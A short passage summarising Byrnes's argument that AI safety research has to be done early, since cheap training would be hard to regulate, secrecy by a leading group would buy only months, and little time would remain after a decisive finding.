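Byrnes concludes that safety research has to happen before the new approach looks relevant. He doubts that governments could regulate researchers who publish small experiments online, and if training is as cheap as he thinks, tens of thousands of groups could afford it. A leading group that kept its methods secret might slow down on purpose, but he expects this to gain months at best. The case for early preparation holds even if the final stage takes ten years rather than his two, because a short transfer lag would leave little time to begin the work after the decisive finding came out.
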